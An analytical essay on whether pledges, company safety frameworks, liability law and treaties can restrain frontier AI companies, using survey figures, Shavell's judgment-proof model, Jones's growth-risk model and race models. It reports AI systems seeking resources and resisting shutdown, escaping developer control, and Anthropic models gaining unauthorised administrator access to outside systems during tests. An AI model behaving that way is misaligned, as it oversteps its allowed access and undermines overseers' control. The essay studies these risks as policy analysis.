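# Can industry commitments and treaties restrain a company that profits from a small risk of human extinction?

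## What is the problem, and what kinds of promise are meant to solve it?

Companies that make dangerous products often promise to limit the danger. They write mottoes and policies, sign pledges and make agreements with competitors, and governments add laws and treaties when they think promises are not enough. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) strains these arrangements unusually hard because a company that builds the most capable system early may gain billions of dollars, while everyone alive bears the risk that the system escapes human control and does irreparable harm.

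In economics, an *externality* is a harm that a decision imposes on people other than the person who makes it, such as smoke from a factory. An *extinction-scale risk* is a chance, however small, of an event that kills all or nearly all people. A company that runs such a risk for profit creates about the largest externality possible. Its executives and shareholders would die too, so they bear some of the risk, but they are a tiny share of the eight billion people at stake. The companies in question are the *frontier AI companies*, which train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others.

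The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares developing advanced AI to a taxi ride. A family sits in the back seat as a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. The AI case differs in that nobody knows the probability, both the benefits and the possible deaths are vastly greater, and no AI company has asked the people it puts at risk. Häggström thinks these differences all strengthen the case for restraint. That is a little hasty, since a very large benefit is a reason to accept more risk, but the failure to ask does strengthen the case.

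### Why some of the people who build AI fear it

Häggström's argument for taking the danger seriously rests on three claims. A machine could be far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world. Someone could build it fairly soon. And unless its developers give it goals that fit human interests, it may pursue other goals at human expense. Häggström regards the timing as the most debatable of these. The theoretical argument for the third claim is that having plenty of resources and staying switched on would help a system reach nearly any goal, so a capable system may seek both. In laboratory tests, current systems have also behaved badly despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

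According to Fortune (2026), researchers inside the companies worry most about *recursive self-improvement* combined with *misalignment*. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors, and each generation builds the next faster than people could. Misalignment is a gap between what a system aims at and what its developers intended, and it may stay hidden until the system has more freedom or ability. If both occur, a fault in one generation could pass to several more before anyone notices it.

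*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four routes to disaster: loss of control, malicious use (such as terrorists making a new pathogen with AI's help), accidents inside the organisations that develop AI, and competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy systems they know to be unsafe. The paper counts competition as a source of danger in its own right, which is why a promise by one careful company may achieve little.

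Company heads know this. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Häggström reasonably concludes that ignorance cannot explain why they keep developing AI.

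Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone by the end of the decade. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

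### How large is the risk?

Nobody can measure the risk that AI will cause human extinction, and the published figures are opinions, some gathered more carefully than others. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% on most wordings, but 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of the AI. That is odd, because extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Different respondents saw each wording, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap gives some idea of how unreliable these numbers are.

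A more recent estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with strong forecasting records). In May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, which is well short of extinction. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Some respondents thought smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before the death toll got that high.

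Superforecasters asked specifically about extinction have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 exercise that Grace and colleagues summarise, their median probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%, or about one in 260, compared with 3% among AI experts.

Individual estimates vary much more. The list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Amodei at 10–25%. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gave 10–20% in August 2026 and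 said in the same interview that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the remark and adds that there is no scientific way to set the odds.

Some sceptics think the risk negligible. LeCun calls it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Others object to surveys about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because its questions seemed to be written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar answers. This shows that the result does not depend on one wording, but it does not answer Dietterich's complaint,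 because all four questions raise the possibility of extinction before the respondent does.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided that problem by asking an open question. In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misinformation and jobs all ranked higher. They argue that demands for probabilities hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. But the 3% figure doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, because someone can worry most about misinformation and still think there is a 5% chance of extinction. Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field.

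Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that "AI" is too vague a hazard for any such calculation, and notes that the latest alarm coincides with AI companies' plans to sell shares to the public. Many people suspect that talk of extinction is a form of advertising. The AI researcher David Krueger, in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians published by openparliament.ca, called this "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades old and predates Anthropic and OpenAI. He acknowledged that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

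Much of this disagreement matters less to the question of promises than it seems to. If LeCun is right, there is little to restrain, but the superforecasters' estimate of one in 260 leaves a great deal. If the risk can't be measured, the main question is who has to prove what. Häggström would make developers show that a system is safe before they release it, while O'Donovan and colleagues would have policymakers focus on harms that already worry the public.

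### Six kinds of promise

The strength of a promise depends mostly on *verification*, how others check that the maker keeps it, and on the *sanction*, the penalty for breaking it. The table lists the kinds of promise from weakest to strongest.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who checks it | What happens if the maker breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motto or charter | A company's founders or board | Nobody with formal powers; staff and journalists can complain | Embarrassment, perhaps resignations |
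| Published company policy | A company's management | The company, sometimes with outside testers of its choosing | Criticism; the company can also rewrite the policy |
| Pledge signed with a government | Company heads, usually at the government's request | Officials and outside groups, mostly from what the company discloses | Bad publicity and a stronger case for regulation, but no fine |
| Agreement between rivals | Competing companies | The rivals themselves, or an inspector they accept | The others stop keeping it too |
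| National law | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Fines, or orders to change or withdraw a product |
| Treaty | Governments | Other governments, or an international inspectorate | Protests, trade penalties, or withdrawal by the other parties |

The first three are *voluntary commitments*, public promises that no court or regulator can directly enforce. A motto is the easiest to make. Google DeepMind, for example, began with the aim of building superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. By Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders shared this ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI, so the people best placed to judge these good intentions did not rely on them.

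A company policy is more specific. Most frontier AI companies now publish a *frontier safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Testers rated a model from Low to Critical in each area, and the highest of these ratings determined whether OpenAI could release the model. The same company writes the rules, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. A pledge to a government adds an outside audience, but it often adds little else.

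An agreement between rivals lets each company slow down without losing its place in the market to a competitor, as it might if it promised to slow down alone. In July 2026 some 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing them without waiting for the government.

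Unlike everything above it in the table, a law binds companies that never agreed to it. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without needing the company's consent. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave only a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists who expected a later date argued partly that voluntary restraint by the industry substitutes for state action. If they are right, a weak promise can do harm by delaying a stronger one.

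The usual argument for a treaty is that national laws apply only within a country's borders. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury responded to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Häggström wants strict American regulation followed by binding international agreements, and doubts that Chinese leaders want to destroy the world any more than American leaders do. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a deal could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. A treaty also binds governments rather than companies, so it restrains a company only through the laws that the company's own government passes and enforces.

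The ranking is therefore rough. A treaty without inspectors may achieve less than a company policy that employees are willing to resign over.

### When does a promise count as restraint?

A promise restrains a company only if it leads the company to make a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made. The company might delay a release, lose revenue, or move staff and computing power from the next product to safety work. A company that promises to test its models before release gives up nothing if it would have tested them anyway to find faults that annoy customers.

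Being candid about a risk does not meet this test either. OpenAI wrote honestly in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research into those risks, but it still released the model. The lack of a disaster so far is also weak evidence that companies' safety procedures work. As Häggström points out, the models released so far have caused no society-wide catastrophe mostly because they were not yet capable enough to seriously test those procedures.

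It is hard to know what a company would have done without its promise. Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took that as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level. Before crediting a promise with that decision, we would need to know what Anthropic lost by the delay and whether it had other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or fear of lawsuits. Outsiders rarely see the internal plans that would settle this, but they can check whether a release slipped after a safety finding, whether rivals without the same promise went ahead, and whether the company kept its word once doing so became expensive. Even a large sacrifice can fail to make anyone safer, for instance if a less careful competitor takes the lead.

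## Why might a company accept a small chance of human extinction?

A company that weighs only its own gains and losses can knowingly take a risk that is terrible for the world. This can happen even if no one at the company wishes the world harm or makes a mistake in the calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $50 billion by launching an AI system now instead of spending another year on safety work (these figures are invented). The launch has some probability *p* of killing everyone, in which case the company loses its entire $1 trillion value, but no more. So the launch is profitable in expectation if *p* × $1 trillion is less than $50 billion, which means any *p* below 5%.

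Extinction would also kill the other 8 billion people. At $1 million per life, their deaths come to a loss of $8,000 trillion, so the same gain would justify a risk of only about 0.0006%. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of launching early, because customers usually get more out of a useful product than they pay for it. If the early launch is worth $1 trillion to society as a whole, the acceptable risk rises to about 0.0125%, but the company would still accept a risk 400 times as high.

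| What counts | Gain from launching early | Loss in a catastrophe | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's gain and loss | $50 billion | $1 trillion | 5% (1 in 20) |
| The company's gain, everyone's loss | $50 billion | $8 quadrillion | about 0.0006% (1 in 160,000) |
| Everyone's gain and loss | $1 trillion | $8 quadrillion | about 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) |

A price of $1 million per life is low. American estimates reach about $10 million for a 40-year-old, and using that figure would cut the last two limits to a tenth. The example also leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Häggström cites a conservative estimate of 10 quadrillion future people, more than a million times the number now alive.

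Some philosophers distrust any calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, but their doubt doesn't help the company in the example, because 5% is not a tiny probability. Häggström shares some of that doubt. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and he doesn't call such a risk forbidden on the arithmetic alone. The company would also launch more than once. If each launch carried a 5% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after fourteen launches, and sooner if rivals did the same.

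### Why the threat of lawsuits does not close the gap

The law has long dealt with externalities by making whoever causes a harm pay for it, so that they take it into account beforehand. This approach fails in several ways when the harm is $8 quadrillion.

One is *limited liability*. When a company causes more harm than it can pay for, its shareholders lose the value of their shares, but victims cannot normally claim the shareholders' houses or savings. That is why the company's loss in the example cannot exceed $1 trillion.

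In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal scholar Steven Shavell (1986) analyzed how people and companies behave when they are *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all of that damage. It may also spend too little on safety.

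In Shavell's model, spending *x* on care lowers the probability of an accident to *p*(*x*). If the accident does harm *L*, the best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. A company whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, so it spends less on care. A safety measure that removes a 0.01% risk of catastrophe would be worth $100 million to the trillion-dollar company and $800 billion to everyone together.

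That assumes *strict liability*, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell finds that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing if an accident happens, whereas under strict liability care only makes having to pay less likely. But the court has to know what proper care is, and nobody knows how much testing is enough for a system that may conceal its goals. And if proper care costs far more than the company expects to lose by being careless, it can still save money by being careless.

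After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so even a company that could pay $8 quadrillion in damages would never have to. Shavell had no reason to consider this additional difficulty.

An insurer can pay for harm that a company can't afford, but Shavell shows why companies buy too little insurance. If a person with $30,000 in assets insures against a $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. If a government makes insurance compulsory, the company pays a premium equal to the harm it is likely to do. Whether it also takes more care depends on how well the insurer can monitor it. An insurer that can't tell how well a nuclear plant trains its operators can't charge more for bad training, so an insured plant has less reason to train them than an uninsured plant with its own assets at stake.

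AI companies already face potential losses that insurance may not fully cover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors in 2026 that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic's policies did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An insurer has no reason to charge a premium that reflects the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay the claim. A government could tax the risk instead, but it would have to choose among very different estimates of the probability.

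Shavell's other remedies have similar problems. A law that let only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm do dangerous work would exclude every company. Extending liability to parent companies and investors adds some assets, but nowhere near enough. Safety regulation doesn't depend on anyone's assets, but its effectiveness depends on how well the regulator knows what to require, and a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. The threat of prison may deter executives when the threat of damages does not, if prosecutors can act on a violation before the catastrophe.

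#### Could courts charge for near-misses?

A more promising reply is that courts can act before the catastrophe. If an AI system escapes its developers' control, it will probably do so in small ways first, and survivors will be able to sue. A court could add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation for the harm done, to make the company pay for the larger disaster it risked. If there are a million near-misses for every extinction, charging the company $8 billion per near-miss, which it could afford, would make it face the full expected cost of $8 quadrillion.

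The scheme depends heavily on the ratio of near-misses to extinctions. With a thousand near-misses per extinction, each charge would have to be $8 trillion, eight times the company's worth, which would make it judgment-proof again. The company could pay the charge only if near-misses were at least 8,000 times as common as extinction. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the first serious failure might cause extinction before there was any near-miss to charge for.

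Courts would already have possible near-misses to consider. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Anthropic published these incidents itself, but heavy damages for near-misses would give the next company a reason to hide them. Liability would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents and someone to check the reports. Then it could make companies noticeably more careful, even if it never lowered the risk they accept from 5% to 0.0125%.

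### Why caring about humanity may not be enough

Hardly anybody at a company wants humanity to die out. Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people might still launch a system they believed could cause human extinction.

Grace imagines someone who must decide whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built or try to call the project off. They think models will become dangerous at some size, and that there is a 1% chance this model is that large. They care a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than a tenth of their career, so they deploy the model if calling off the project would set their career back by more than that. They would have to care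 about humanity's future a hundred times as much as their career to give up the whole career over a 1% risk.

A smaller example is a client choosing between a $100 AI lawyer and a $10,000 human one. The client believes that relying on AI systems is slowly taking power away from humanity, and cares about this, but one client adds very little to the problem, and $9,900 is a lot of money. The temptation to use a dangerous system is stronger for people who expect others to use it regardless.

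People do put their own interests above strangers'. As AI Impacts notes, few people give away much of what they own, even though the poor would gain more from it than they do. Grace also expected that in many cases the harm would arrive decades after the decision, which would make it easy to discount. That point is weaker now, since some of the people building AI fear extinction within ten years. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on a long delay, and it means that hiring people with good values does not by itself solve the problem. To refuse any risk above 0.0125% for a $50 billion gain, a company would have to treat a catastrophe as 400 times worse than its own destruction.

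Unlike tobacco and asbestos executives, who could avoid their own products, AI executives have a real reason for caution because they and their children would die too. But that reason covers only their own lives and those of the people close to them. Suppose an executive values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the usual American figure, and expects to gain $100 million personally from an early launch. They would accept a risk of up to 1%. That is lower than the company's 5%, but still 80 times too high for everyone else. An executive who is sure that the risk is close to zero will feel no restraint, and a career spent building the technology probably encourages that belief.

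### When might everyone want to take the risk?

So far the company has looked greedy because society's gain from an early launch was only $1 trillion, but enthusiasts expect far more from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk humanity should accept if AI makes everybody much richer. In his model, a single planner decides for everyone and counts all the gains and losses, so the externality disappears.

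Each year of running the AI raises consumption (what people have to live on) by a fraction *g*, and brings a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Let *v*(*c*) be what people would pay for one more year of life when they consume *c* a year, measured in years of consumption. In symbols, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing that people get from a year at that level and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Another year of AI costs *δ* × *v*(*c*) in expected lost life and gains *g* in growth. The planner should therefore keep the AI running until

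*v*(*c*) = *g* / *δ*.

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. Jones supposes that AI brings growth of 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and considers two extinction risks that he says he made up. If the risk is 2% a year, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so humanity should switch the AI off immediately. If the risk is 1% a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, so humanity should keep using the AI until it is rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

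How long the planner runs the AI depends on *risk aversion*, written *γ*, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If *γ* is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people who already live comfortably gain little from becoming far richer. With *γ* = 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of human extinction. With *γ* = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. With *γ* = 3, the risk is 2%.

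In a second version of the model, humanity takes the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three kinds of benefit.

| What AI brings if it does not kill everyone | *γ* just above 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption, at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

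When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a slightly larger gamble than fast growth does. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because they do not lose value as people get richer. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and people might accept a one-in-four chance of dying now in exchange.

These limits are far above 0.0125%, so they are the best starting point for a defense of the companies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might prevent extinction from other causes. But Jones compares having AI with never having it, while a company that launches early brings the benefits forward by a year or less. In the worked example, a 2% risk would require a gain of $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Jones also treats a 10% chance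 of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits.

#### The cost of waiting

Delaying AI could also lead to many deaths. If AI could halve a death rate of 1% a year, each year of delay would result in about 40 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or half a percent of humanity. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would be worth it only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point, and a month's delay only if it cut the risk by more than about 0.04 points.

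On these assumptions, the case for delay depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, a year's delay for safety work would prevent at least as many deaths as it caused if it removed a twentieth of the risk. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk entirely. That is a serious argument for haste, and someone who makes it may be sincerely trying to save lives. But it assumes that AI would start halving the death rate almost as soon as it was launched, which no existing system looks close to doing.

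Concern for future generations weakens the case for haste. Jones finds that a planner who cares a great deal about them might accept an extinction risk above 90% to halve the death rate, because they too would live longer. But people born in 2100 would still live longer after a year's delay, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born.

Jones's model also implies that people should be less willing to gamble the richer they are, because the poor gain the most from growth and the rich have the most to lose. Billionaires who run AI companies should therefore be the least willing to take this risk for money. Perhaps they think the risk is small, or want something that money doesn't buy, such as being the ones who build the technology. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's public offering, according to Inquisitr's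 *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). They would keep about $4 billion each on average, so the pledge hardly makes them indifferent to money, but it does suggest that private luxury is not their main motive. The company's incentive stays much the same, because founders who mean to give a fortune to good causes still have a reason to want it to be large.

### What happened when Anthropic warned its investors

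Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 put its warnings about extinction alongside its commercial value. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must file a prospectus that describes its business and what could go wrong with it. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. By Mills's count, the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for the company now called Meta when it went public.

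In the most widely noticed sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) quotes the sentence in full and points out that many critics left out the conditions. Anthropic also said that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

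Investors bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). On the first day of trading, November 19, the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17, up 17% on the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company's value at the close at $1.3 trillion, while Inquisitr puts it at $1.5 trillion at the lower offer price, probably because they count different shares. Either figure makes the trillion-dollar company in the worked example realistic.

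Companies must by law disclose serious risks and can be sued for leaving one out, so their lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones. Anthropic's warning is therefore not an admission that it expects a catastrophe. Mills calls the filing unusually candid, while Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it understates the danger and mentions extinction only briefly. Both judgments seem fair, because the warning is startling for a prospectus but mild compared with Amodei's own estimate.

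The successful sale also doesn't show that investors studied the risk of extinction and found it acceptable. An investor who sold Anthropic shares for fear of extinction would have to put the money somewhere else, and extinction would make that investment worthless too. So a share price can't reflect the danger the way it reflects a lawsuit or a factory fire. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at the ratings agency S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Axios adds that talk of danger may help sales, because companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI.

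The episode does show that the rules protect investors. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, observes that harms to the public appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He thinks this would suit Anthropic because, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh other people's interests alongside its shareholders'. Such a statement would tell the public more, but the public couldn't respond to a warning by selling shares, as investors can.

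### Would smaller accidents make companies careful?

Investors do fear smaller failures. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios that the realistic danger was something like the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which wiped out a good part of that company's market value. Optimists can argue that a company that expects an accident to ruin its reputation will spend money to prevent accidents, and that some of that work may prevent the worst ones as well.

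How much this helps depends on how likely the smaller accidents are. Suppose the early launch in the worked example also carries a 10% chance of an ordinary failure that costs the company $200 billion. The expected gain falls from $50 billion to $30 billion, and the highest extinction risk worth taking falls from 5% to 3%. If the chance of the ordinary failure is 25%, the expected gain disappears and the company waits, even without any extinction risk. Fear for its market value can therefore restrain a company whose product is visibly unreliable, but it does much less when the product works well every day and customers never see the danger.

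## What does competition do to a company that wants to be careful?

The trillion-dollar company in the worked example had no rivals, so waiting a year cost it only some profit. A real company that waits may lose its customers, its best researchers and its lead to a competitor. That can draw even a company that would rather be careful into a *race*, a contest in which being first is so profitable that each competitor is tempted to cut safety work.

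### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100 (these figures are invented too). If both are careful, they have equal chances and expect 50 each. A company that cuts safety work to go faster beats a careful one 90% of the time. But each fast company adds a 2% chance of disaster, and a disaster costs each company 100. A fast company with a careful rival expects 90 − 2 = 88, and the rival expects 10 − 2 = 8. If both go fast, they have equal chances again and expect 50 − 4 = 46 each.

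| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50 each, no added risk | A gets 8, B gets 88, 2% risk |
| A goes fast | A gets 88, B gets 8, 2% risk | 46 each, 4% risk |

Whatever B does, A gains 38 by going fast, and the same is true of B. So both go fast, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A company that promised to be careful on its own would halve the risk of disaster, from 4% to 2%, but its payoff would fall from 46 to 8.

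Fear of disaster is a poor restraint on a company when the risk is small. Going fast raises a company's expected winnings by 40, while its own 2% risk costs it only 2. (The rival's 2% doesn't affect the decision, because the company faces it either way.) Being careful would be the better choice only if a disaster cost the company at least 2,000, or twenty times the prize. A company worth $1 trillion has that much to lose only if the prize is $50 billion or less. If a disaster still cost 100, each fast company would have to add a 40% risk before being careful became the better choice.

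A penalty for going fast can be much smaller. It needs to be at least 38, or at least 76 if cheating is detected only half the time. Both companies should welcome it, because it would let them earn 50 each instead of 46.

Without a penalty, companies may race even when they expect to lose. If each company lost 1,500 in a disaster, two fast companies would expect −10 each. But a company that became careful would expect −20, and one that left the business would expect −30, because its rival could still cause a disaster and it would have no chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same pattern in a fuller model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When there are enough competitors, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has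 negative expected value for them. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is one explanation for why company heads can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

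A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so it costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

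*s* = *μ* / (*en*), and a risk of disaster of 1 − *μ* / (*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own skill *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's skill, only the gap in skill Δ between the best two teams matters. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is the highest level of safety it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to cut safety and overtake it.

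The table shows the risk of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 3. A *μ* of 3 means that skill can matter three times as much as dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 40% |
| Their own skill | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's skill | 30% | 54% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. With more teams, each one wins less often, so its own shortcuts harm it less often. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. If *μ* is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Less enmity between teams always helps, and halving it would eliminate the 40% risk in the table.

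If the slightest lead is certain to win, knowledge of rivals' progress can be dangerous, because a leader who sees a close second will cut precautions to stay ahead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, allow for luck. They find that public knowledge of everyone's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are close to decisive. In other races it often helps, because competitors who discover that they are far apart have less reason to compete. They also find that the race is riskier if losers' AI can cause a disaster too, because losers tend to be the weaker teams that cut corners, and everyone is tempted to rely on other people's precautions.

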